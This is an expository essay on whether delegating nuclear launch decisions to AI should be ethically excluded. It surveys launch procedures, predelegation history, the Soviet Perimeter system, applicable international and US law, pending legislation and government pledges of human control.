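# Whether nuclear launch decisions should be kept from AI on ethical grounds

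## How a nuclear launch is decided and what delegating it to AI would mean

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Each needs a way to detect an attack, decide whether to use the weapons, and send the order to the people who fire them. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, and it includes people and procedures as well as sensors, computers and radios. Computers have been part of it since at least the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked radar stations to the centres that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters. Artificial intelligence is newer, and it raises the possibility that a machine could take over the decision to fire as well as the work that supports it.

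Many officials and scholars hold that humans must make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over that decision. However, Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that no legal framework binds the nuclear-armed states to this principle. The debate is therefore partly about law and partly about whether there are moral reasons to keep machines out of the launch decision even where no rule forbids them.

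The launch decision is the choice to use nuclear weapons, as distinct from the warning before it and the execution after it. The distinction matters because most of the many people and machines involved in a launch do not choose anything.

### The American launch chain

The United States has the best-documented chain. It consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). All of them are governed by two requirements, which Cortino and Murphy call "always/never": the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, however badly the network is damaged, and they must never fire by accident or without that order. These requirements can conflict, because a lock that prevents an unauthorized launch may also delay an authorized one.

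The first warning of an attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines. They send the data to ground stations, which pass it to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which watches for attacks on the continent; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would send out a launch order. Radars at five sites, from Alaska to Greenland and Britain, then find the missile in mid-flight and estimate where it will land. The military wants both kinds of sensor because of past false alarms. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority, explains that satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to mislead both.

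If the warning looks serious, officers bring senior officials and then the president into an emergency conference. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the whole sequence for a scenario in which Russia launches land-based missiles at the United States and the president chooses to fire back before they land.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
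| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's heat and transmits the data |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; warning teams confirm the attack |
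| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon which option to execute and proves his or her identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
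| 35 to 40 | Submarines begin to launch |
| 50 to 60 | American missile warheads strike Russia |

The president has about seven minutes here between the end of the first briefing and the order. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar estimate from some analysts, who give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. This is an optimistic case, because missiles from submarines close to the American coast might arrive in about fifteen minutes, and on Blair's timetable the president would still be deliberating when they landed. Even with land-based missiles, the radar confirmation arrives after the president has begun to weigh a response, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president might order a launch before receiving it.

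A military aide travels with the president carrying the "football", a briefcase of about forty pounds that holds secure communications and the "black book" of prepared strike options. President Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, so the military cut them down to a simpler list, which a former aide to President Clinton likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may also ask STRATCOM for an option that is not on the list, or wait. A plastic card called the "biscuit" carries a code that proves the caller is the president but does not unlock any weapon.

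Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a message of roughly 150 characters with the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes for authentication and unlocking. Crews compare the authentication codes with codes from their own safes. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people. In the missile fields, five two-officer crews together control each squadron of fifty missiles, and each crew votes to launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

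Only one step in the chain involves deciding whether the country should use nuclear weapons. Warning teams judge whether an attack is real, and launch crews check whether an order is genuine.

### One person's choice

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote this "sole authority" into policy in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in 2024. The president may consult advisers but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* notes that no statute limits the power. This authority arose more from events than from design. Harry Truman took control of the bomb in August 1945, after military officials had drafted and approved the order for the first attacks largely without him, and later presidents kept that control. John F. Kennedy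 remarked in 1962 that presidents had this power because of history and not for any logical reason.

Military officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The rest of the chain of command exists to carry out one person's choice quickly and has no procedure for overruling it.

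How much time that person has depends on the situation. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) distinguishes three contingencies for which the American system prepares. In first use, the president orders a nuclear attack although no enemy has launched one. There is no deadline, and Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking why the president was raising nuclear weapons at all. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands, which is the situation in the table. A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack, and the president can wait to see what has happened before ordering it.

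Launch on warning gives a president only minutes to decide, but nothing requires the president to use it. American submarines at sea might survive an attack, and bombers can leave their bases early. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate later, which would be terrible for the country but would carry far less risk of answering a false alarm. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that in some crises leaders may have days or weeks. The time pressure that might tempt a government to use AI for a faster decision therefore comes partly from the government's own wish to keep the option of firing before the enemy's warheads arrive.

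Nuclear command systems and launch authority vary between countries. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that Russia, like the United States, has a vast Cold War system with hundreds of connected parts under a single decision-maker. China has a much simpler network with little old hardware, so it can install new technology faster. It also officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has never done. India and Pakistan place authority in councils under their prime ministers. A rule meant to apply in all these countries would therefore have to require a human decision without specifying that a president makes it.

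### In the loop and on the loop

Governments usually express that rule with a phrase from engineering, saying that a human must be "in the loop", which means that nothing happens until a person acts. When a human is "on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. If a bomb kills the supervisor or cuts the telephone line, the first system does not launch and the second does.

American policy uses the stricter phrase. In a 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use (reproduced in Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). That covers warning and execution as well as the president's decision. STRATCOM also said it will use AI to speed up human decision-making.

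Cortino and Murphy take "human in the loop" to mean that a human is the authoritative and morally responsible decision-maker. But in its plain engineering sense, the phrase requires only that a person do something before the weapon fires, and they can do that without deciding anything. The United States has objected to the phrase in a United Nations discussion of autonomous weapons, arguing that many platforms already in common use involve very little human interaction. To tell whether a government has handed the launch decision to AI, one needs to know what the person in the loop is free to do.

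### What counts as delegation

Delegating a launch decision to AI means giving a machine the power to settle whether nuclear weapons are launched, with no later human choice needed. An AI that only advises lacks this power, because a human still chooses whether to launch. Under delegation, a person may still have to carry out the machine's decision, for example by turning a key. The decision is delegated once the arrangement comes into force, even if no attack ever comes and the machine never launches a weapon. An AI that could only refuse a launch would fall outside this definition, because it could never bring one about.

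Whether a launch decision has been delegated to AI doesn't depend on how sophisticated the AI is. Missile-warning systems already use what Mishra and Reiner call rule-based AI, programs that follow fixed rules to identify a missile launch and then report it to human operators for validation. If engineers connected such a program directly to the launch order, they would delegate the decision as completely as if they had used the most capable neural network, although the quality of the decisions would differ.

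Most current and planned uses of AI in this field are decision support, meaning the software sorts information or proposes options but does not choose. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Other software at NORAD and STRATCOM presents options and their consequences to leaders who have very little time. Some of the software acts on its own in a limited way. The American warning system automatically generates an alert when sensor data cross a set threshold and two independent kinds of sensor agree. The alert goes to people, who may disbelieve it. Such software can strongly influence a president, and a bad alert could contribute to a disastrous decision, but its output does not itself trigger a launch.

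It is uncertain how far modern AI has already entered these systems. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that integration was under way, based on STRATCOM's stated priorities and partnerships between AI companies and American nuclear laboratories. That is weak evidence about operational systems, and many details of those systems are secret. Two months later Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Both accounts concern AI that supports human decisions.

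Automation can also be used after the president has decided to launch, when pre-programmed software can compose the authenticated launch message far faster than a clerk could. Cortino and Murphy define autonomous command and control as a system that will "execute operations without human input", which, read literally, might include this software. But the software only carries out a decision that a person has already made, even if it can make errors in doing so, such as sending a garbled or mistaken message.

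#### Predelegation to officers

A leader can also hand the launch decision to other people through predelegation, which authorizes subordinate officers in advance to launch in stated circumstances. President Dwight Eisenhower's orders are the standard example. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no reliable way to get an order from the president to the forces quickly. In April 1956 Eisenhower first allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In May 1957 he issued a broader authorization for cases in which "the urgency of time and circumstances" did not permit a specific decision by the president, and detailed instructions to commanders followed in 1959. The military's instructions to the bomber force, preserved in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, describe predelegation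 as an emergency measure in case an attack disrupted communications.

Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* reports that up to seven senior commanders held predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Predelegation is dangerous, the paper explains, because it has to work when every link to the president is dead. The commander must therefore already have everything needed to issue an order that looks legitimate to subordinates, and the only remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity. Eisenhower wrote parts of the predelegation directive himself and worried about the authority spreading. Documents published by the National Security Archive show particular concern that commanders should not pass it further down the ranks without the president's approval.

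Predelegation resembles delegation to a machine in that the leader gives up the final decision before knowing the facts, but it leaves that decision to a person. An officer with Eisenhower's instructions still had to judge whether the attack was real, whether the president was truly out of reach, and whether to fire. Other orders left less room for judgment. From 1957 to 1968, standing instructions code-named Furtherance called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever of the two had carried it out. President Lyndon Johnson revised them after his advisers recommended it in October 1968. An officer under such an order is meant to act rather like an automatic device, but can still hesitate, as the device could not.

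Knight-Boyle concludes that the United States eventually abolished predelegation, and traces what appears to be the last formal authority, for the defence of North America, to 1992. But Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know whether any remains. Knight-Boyle's account has the advantage of a specific date and interviews with a former STRATCOM commander, but the details remain officially secret. Kehler said the United States retreated from predelegation because the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. Better communications and warning also helped by removing much of the original reason for the policy.

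### Four hard cases

#### Perimeter

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to building a machine that could retaliate by itself. Its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, so Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, it went on duty in 1985.

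Perimeter's sensors looked for seismic shocks, flashes of light and pressure waves from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the readings fitted an attack, the system tested its connection to the war room of the General Staff, the Soviet high command. If the line was working and between fifteen minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that the leadership was alive and able to give its own orders. If the line was dead, Perimeter bypassed the normal layers of command and passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. This account comes from HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a radio hobbyists' wiki and so a weak source, although The National Interest's *Dead Hand* also describes what happened when the line was dead in the same way.

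David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* reports that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic launch system, had second thoughts, and built a semi-automatic one that left the decision to three surviving duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. If the officers went ahead, command missiles would take off from hardened silos and broadcast launch codes to the nuclear missiles that had survived. According to Beudot, those missiles would launch even if their crews were dead. The National Interest instead describes the signal as an authorization to anyone still in the silos, in which case the launch would also depend on them.

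On Hoffman's account, Perimeter left the launch decision to people and could not fire without it. The machine determined that an attack had taken place, that the high command was gone, and that authority now belonged to three particular officers. They decided whether to fire, and then automation took over again. This amounted to predelegation with an automatic trigger. The officers' freedom was narrow, because they would have known very little beyond what Perimeter's own sensors reported.

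Blair (1993) gave a different account, writing that Perimeter allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. He described a Soviet exercise of the system on November 13, 1984, in which two long-range missiles flew forty minutes apart. If no officer had to choose, Perimeter fully delegated the launch decision. The evidence that officers had to choose is somewhat better. Valery Yarynich, who served in the Soviet missile forces, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, and West Hawaii Today (2012) describes them as places where a handful of duty officers might have to make the decision. A fully automatic system would have given such a crew little to do. Writers still disagree about how autonomous Perimeter was. The answer matters a great deal because whether three people could refuse to launch determines whether the decision was delegated,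 even if the sensors, logic and missiles are the same.

#### A leader who switches on the system days earlier

Suppose a president in a severe crisis activates a system that will retaliate automatically if it detects nuclear explosions on national territory. Four days later, it detects them and fires. One can argue that the president made the decision and the machine only carried it out, as a time bomb carries out the intention of the person who set it.

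Unlike a timer, the automatic system has to judge whether an attack has happened, and it launches the weapons if it concludes that one has. Ordinary launch orders already contain a launch time, so a gap between choice and firing is normal. Dumbacher describes a proposal, "decide under attack", that would lengthen the gap on purpose. The president would learn of an assault, choose to retaliate, and tell the military to wait until a later hour, so a human would have judged the event before the wait began. The president who switched on the automatic system chose four days before there was an event to judge. Whether an attack has really happened is the hardest question in the launch process. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that warning can yield very high confidence but almost never certainty. By leaving that question to the machine, the president has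 chosen a policy and delegated the decision in the particular case.

Adding an off switch does not change this. The system can still launch without any further human choice, even though a president who can cancel it at any moment is on the loop. The switch may make the system much safer while communications work, but an automatic system of this kind is meant for the situation in which the people who could use the switch are dead.

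#### An officer who must press the button

In another arrangement, software assesses the attack and displays an instruction to launch, and an officer has strict orders to press a button whenever the instruction appears. A human is literally in the loop, since nothing happens until the officer acts. But the officer has no authority to question the instruction, so the decision has been delegated to the software.

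Having a human at the final step of a launch reveals little about who decided on it. Missile crews also turn their keys on instruction and have no authority to question a valid order, so one could object that if their obedience is compatible with human control, so is that of an officer who acts on an AI's instruction. But the crews carry out a president's choice, whereas the officer carries out the result of a calculation, even though the physical act may be identical.

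The officer might disobey, and that possibility has some value. But a government that wanted to count on it would have to give the officer permission to refuse, enough information and time to do so sensibly, and the power to stop the launch by refusing. In an American missile squadron, a launch could go ahead even if most of the officers refused, because two crews are enough to carry it out. An officer with real authority to refuse would be the person who decides, and the software would go back to being decision support.

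#### Software that picks the targets

Adaptive targeting means updating and reordering targets as new intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate and compare alternative strike options continuously, whereas older methods relied on fixed plans. In the last years of the Cold War, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had already sponsored the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), which explored using AI to redraw nuclear target plans quickly. Like the newer proposals, SAPE dealt with planning and did not give a computer the launch decision.

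Software that does its work before the president chooses is decision support. American practice for new strike options follows this sequence. Even in a crisis, lawyers and planners review an option before the president sees it, though the procedure is shorter. Software that makes choices after the president has given the order is harder to classify. Suppose the president approves a strike with twenty warheads on a list of missile silos, and a program assigns each warhead to a silo. The president has decided to use the weapons and chosen the targets, and the program works out how to carry out the strike.

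Now suppose the order is only to retaliate, and the program decides whether to launch five warheads or five hundred, and whether to target silos or sites near cities. A person has decided that there will be a nuclear strike, but the program decides whether to launch the other 495 warheads, with no further human choice needed. By the definition above, that part of the launch decision has passed to the program. STRATCOM's briefing to the president includes the expected civilian deaths under each option, which makes sense only if choosing among the options is part of the decision. Humans therefore keep the launch decision only to the extent that their order specifies what the weapons are to do.

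## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

No treaty specifically bars a nuclear-armed state from handing its launch decision to a machine, and the US Congress has not enacted an enforceable ban. Governments have promised to keep humans in control, but those promises are not legally binding. Existing law limits when a state may use nuclear weapons and against which targets, and some lawyers argue that parts of it already require a human decision. If that argument fails, anyone who objects to delegation has to rely on moral reasons.

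### The law of armed conflict

Three rules of war matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. States wrote these rules into a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, and Britain and France joined on the understanding that its new rules covered only conventional weapons. But the basic principles also bind states as custom, and the United States accepts that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear strikes.

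Distinction and proportionality concern a strike's targets and effects. Firing a warhead at a city to kill the people living there would be illegal whether a machine launched it or a president ordered it. Firing one at a warship far out at sea might be lawful in either case. Neither rule gives an obvious reason to treat the automation itself as illegal.

The duty to take precautions is more promising, because it falls on people and some precautions must be taken close to the time of the attack. A president who switches on an automatic system four days before it fires cannot check what the targets will look like on the day, and may be dead when the strike should be called off. But the duty covers only "feasible" precautions, so a defender of the system could reply that the planners took all of those when they chose the targets, and that nobody can recall a missile after a human launch either.

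Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that existing international law can already be read as requiring meaningful human control, even over software that only advises. In their view, a person who rubber-stamps the machine's suggestions does not provide that control. In one of their examples, from conventional war, Israeli personnel in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each bombing target marked by a program called Lavender, according to press investigations, although roughly 10 percent of its identifications were errors. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice violates the duty to take precautions.

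If they are right, a state can break the law by how it decides as well as by what it hits, and a fully automatic launch would be harder to defend than a hurried human one. However, the facts about Gaza come largely from anonymous sources, and the legal reading is the view of three scholars. The scholars themselves want a new treaty to spell out the requirement or, failing that, changes to national doctrines and military manuals.

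Governments have debated the same issue since 2014 in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a UN report on those talks, in which states agreed that people need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings to ensure its use is lawful. The report also lists abilities operators need, such as interrupting or deactivating the weapon. But Russia rejects the notion of "meaningful" control, and the United States prefers to speak of "ensuring that machines help effectuate the intention of commanders". A retaliation system that carried out a president's exact intention after the president had died could meet the American standard.

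### Self-defence and the 1996 opinion

Separate rules govern whether a state may use force at all. Under the UN Charter, a state may defend itself against an armed attack, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. If an automatic system fired because of a false alarm, there would have been no attack to defend against. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can excuse the state. Amoroso and colleagues note that scholars have written relatively little about this question of "putative" self-defence, and mostly in relation to cyberattacks.

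An automatic launch would make the question harder because the excuse depends on a good-faith belief that an attack is happening, and there may be nobody who held that belief when the machine fired. The state could claim only that its leaders had trusted the machine beforehand. Even if lawyers rejected that excuse, they would be condemning the mistaken strike, and the rule would not stop a state from building the system.

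The best-known judicial statement on nuclear weapons is an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice gave in 1996 at the General Assembly's request. The Court found no comprehensive ban on the weapons as such. It concluded that using them would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the Court's president broke the tie. Amoroso and colleagues overstate the opinion when they call extreme self-defence "the only exception" to the general rule, because the Court left that case undecided.

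The opinion does not bind states, and the General Assembly had not asked who or what may take the launch decision. But the Court could not decide whether any nuclear strike would be lawful in the situation for which a government would most likely build automatic retaliation, an attack that could kill its leaders and destroy the country.

### The ban treaty and a law that points the other way

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is much stricter. Its parties may never develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so they cannot automate a launch either. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined this one. The treaty also has no rule specific to AI, since it bans a launch whether a president or a machine orders it.

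National law can even favour automation. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, which Su and colleagues cite for allowing pre-emptive use, also calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. Such a strike could be "automatic" without a machine deciding, since officers could carry it out under standing orders, much as American commanders could under predelegation. But if North Korean engineers built a machine to do it, they could claim the law authorized them.

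### What American law contains

The closest thing to an American ban is section 1638 of *Public Law 118-159* (2024), the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law on December 23, 2024. The quotations here come from AGORA's unofficial copy, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force, which welcomes AI for early warning, secure communications and planning but urges care that it does not make strategic weapons easier to compromise. The section then states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons.

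The section is weaker than it first appears. It cuts off no money and creates no penalty, and its wording concerns the execution of a president's decision more than the decision itself. An officer who must press a button whenever a program displays an instruction would still be supplying a positive human action. The clause can reasonably be read to assume that the president has decided something, so a machine's choice would fall outside it. But a president who had switched on an automatic system could claim to have made the decision already.

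The section's text does not ensure that final authorization stays "firmly under human control", although Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says it does in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

#### Bills that would go further

Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed a ban in 2023. According to *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, by the law professors Deeks and Waxman (2023), the bill would have barred the government from spending federal money to use an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. It made no exception for a country already under attack, so it would have covered automatic retaliation. It would also have covered software that chose the targets after a president ordered a strike.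 Congress did not enact it.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which covers several military uses of AI. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. Because "execute" could be read broadly or narrowly, the ban might rule out software that merely transmits a president's order, or it might allow a program to decide on a launch as long as people turned the keys.

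The defence bill for fiscal 2027 may end up with different wording. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills, they include a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch. That wording would address the launch decision directly, unlike "execute" or "positive human actions".

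But the Senate never passed the committee's bill. On July 14 senators voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House released a version the same day and that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. Negotiators often drop committee provisions, and it is not yet confirmed that the nuclear clause survived. If it did, it will still have no legal force until the bill becomes law.

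#### The Pentagon's own rules

Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this doesn't require manual control, so a person can study the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. If this standard were the only one applied to nuclear forces, it might permit a president to activate automatic retaliation during a crisis.

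American nuclear policy has been stricter. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the same human-in-the-loop promise that STRATCOM made to Congress in 2025. But the executive branch can change both the review and the directive without asking Congress. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress of such a waiver within thirty days.

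On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. It is not yet confirmed whether a revised version has appeared. The order called for AI systems that respect the chain of command, a phrase that leaves open whether a machine could be part of that chain. The House's draft of the fiscal 2027 bill was more specific. It would require procedures to identify the human commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

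### Whether Congress could impose a ban

Any statutory ban would cause a constitutional dispute, because the president is commander in chief. Deeks and Waxman set out the arguments each side would probably make, using Markey's bill as the example.

The executive branch would argue that Congress may not dictate military tactics. The Supreme Court once wrote that the president may employ the forces "in the manner he may deem most effectual", and how a weapon is launched can look like a matter of tactics. Supporters of a ban would answer that it sets general policy for a kind of weapon system and does not tell the president how to fight a particular battle. If Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, it should also be able to limit how the president uses it.

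There is little precedent for either side. Deeks and Waxman found only one statute that restricted a president's use of an existing weapon. It covered anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it affected practice. But Congress has regulated the custody of nuclear weapons from the beginning. In 1946 it gave them to a civilian commission, which would transfer them to the military when the president directed. Deeks and Waxman think that presidents' lawyers often exaggerate the president's exclusive power over tactics, and that Congress probably has significant authority here, although its limits are unclear.

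They also suggest a safer form of the ban, which would prohibit spending on developing an autonomous launch system. The Constitution gives Congress the power to create military forces, so Congress has clearer authority over what to build than over how to use it. A spending ban would also be more practical, because if the system already existed, a president who believed that the nation's survival was at stake might claim a constitutional right to override the ban. Engineers would struggle to design a machine that could act alone only in the rare cases where that claim was valid, so it is much simpler not to build one.

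#### A machine as the president's delegate

A more unusual objection concerns the president's power to choose subordinates. In 1860 Attorney General Jeremiah Black advised President James Buchanan that the commander in chief could decide "what officer shall perform any particular duty". In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took a similar view of a bill that would have kept American troops out of United Nations command, writing that the president alone chooses who exercises operational command. Deeks and Waxman expect the executive branch to conclude that the president may pick any actor for a military task, and they add that, logically, the actor perhaps need not be human.

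If that is right, a ban on AI in the launch decision would be unconstitutional for the same reason as a law dictating which general must lead an attack. However, the old opinions are about officers and "particular persons". An officer holds a legal position, takes orders and must refuse illegal ones. A court could accept those opinions and still find that installing a machine differs from appointing a subordinate. Supporters of a ban could add that it protects the president's authority by preventing a machine from exercising it. This argument works well against automation that is introduced gradually without the president's approval, but less well against a president who has chosen it.

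Congress's power to stop a president from delegating launch decisions would depend largely on where the president's power to launch comes from. In a 1981 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel conceded that Congress can stop a president from delegating a duty that comes from a statute. But a president answering a nuclear attack would probably rely on the Constitution, where Congress's position is weaker. According to the opinion, the commander in chief cannot delegate his ultimate responsibilities but can make arrangements with "civilian and military subordinates" so that the chain of command can work "swiftly and effectively" in an emergency. Advocates of automation promise the same speed, but the arrangements described in the opinion are with people.

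Congress has often assigned military decisions to specific officials. For example, it has required the secretary of defense to certify certain conditions before troops leave South Korea. But Deeks and Waxman know of no case in which it required a president to make an operational decision personally. They think a president might sign a ban while reserving the right to apply it only in ways consistent with the commander in chief's powers, and then announce that there are no plans for autonomous launch. That would leave the constitutional question unanswered.

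Secrecy would make a ban harder to enforce. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks notes that presidents often classify their delegations of military power, and cites Eisenhower's predelegation to show how much they can delegate. In *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, she finds that Congress, and sometimes even the president, does not know the full range of delegations in force, so she proposes ways to reveal them. If no such measure is adopted, a president might delegate a launch decision to a machine without Congress finding out.

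### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all "critical" actions, the same broad terms STRATCOM later used with Congress. Shanahan observes that their paper did not mention AI. The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also nonbinding, so either leader's successor could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

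The United States tried to get other countries to make the broader promise. It included the promise in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the final version that November did not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues explain that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected. Some said in private that promising human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to decide on a nuclear strike. These officials wanted nobody to use the weapons, which is also the aim of the ban treaty.

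Counts of the governments that have made such a promise differ. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will remain in control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. But in October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia or India either. Newer statements may explain part of the difference, as may a looser definition of a promise.

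Seven governments may support human control without having promised the same thing. In December 2024 General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because Russia had not fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine work. Better technology could change that judgment. India reserves the decision for its political council, but the government published that arrangement in 2003, long before the present debate about AI. Pakistan has gone further by endorsing the Blueprint for Action, a statement on military AI from an international summit in 2024. Su and colleagues point out that states have still not worked out which actions count as "critical".

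In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution was a recommendation, so it could show what most governments wanted but could not compel the nuclear powers to comply. Non-nuclear states also raised the issue in papers for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One group warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation", and another listed design flaws, biased data and misuse among the dangers. These warnings apply not only to the launch decision but also to the computer-generated information that leaders receive before they make it. The treaty has no rule about how its five recognized nuclear powers make launch decisions, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. A joint promise by the five would therefore leave out several nuclear-armed states, and other governments would still need a way to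 check whether the five were keeping it.

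## What an ethical exclusion is and how it differs from a legal ban

An ethical exclusion is a moral prohibition on delegating the nuclear launch decision to AI, and it applies whether or not any law forbids the delegation. A legal ban depends on a treaty, a statute or another binding rule. Both can cover the same act. Murder, for example, is both illegal and wrong, and it would still be wrong if a legislature repealed the law against it. Someone who believes in an ethical exclusion likewise thinks that giving a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons would be wrong even if it were legal.

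| | Legal ban | Ethical exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its force | A treaty, statute or other binding rule | The moral reasons against delegation |
| Whom it binds | States that join the treaty, or officials subject to the statute | Anyone who could delegate the decision or help to do so |
| Whether an emergency or a new statute can lift it | A legislature can repeal it, and a state can leave a treaty or claim an emergency exception | A statute cannot; an emergency can only if the moral reasons no longer hold |
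| Enforcement | Courts, budgets, inspections, penalties | Conscience, refusal, resignation, public criticism |
| A state outside every treaty | Only custom and the state's own laws apply | It applies as it does everywhere else |

North Korea illustrates the last row. Its 2022 law calls for an automatic strike, and no treaty specifically forbids it to build a machine to carry out that strike. Someone who believes in an ethical exclusion can still object to the machine for the same reasons they would object to an American one, but the objection would not stop North Korean engineers from building it.

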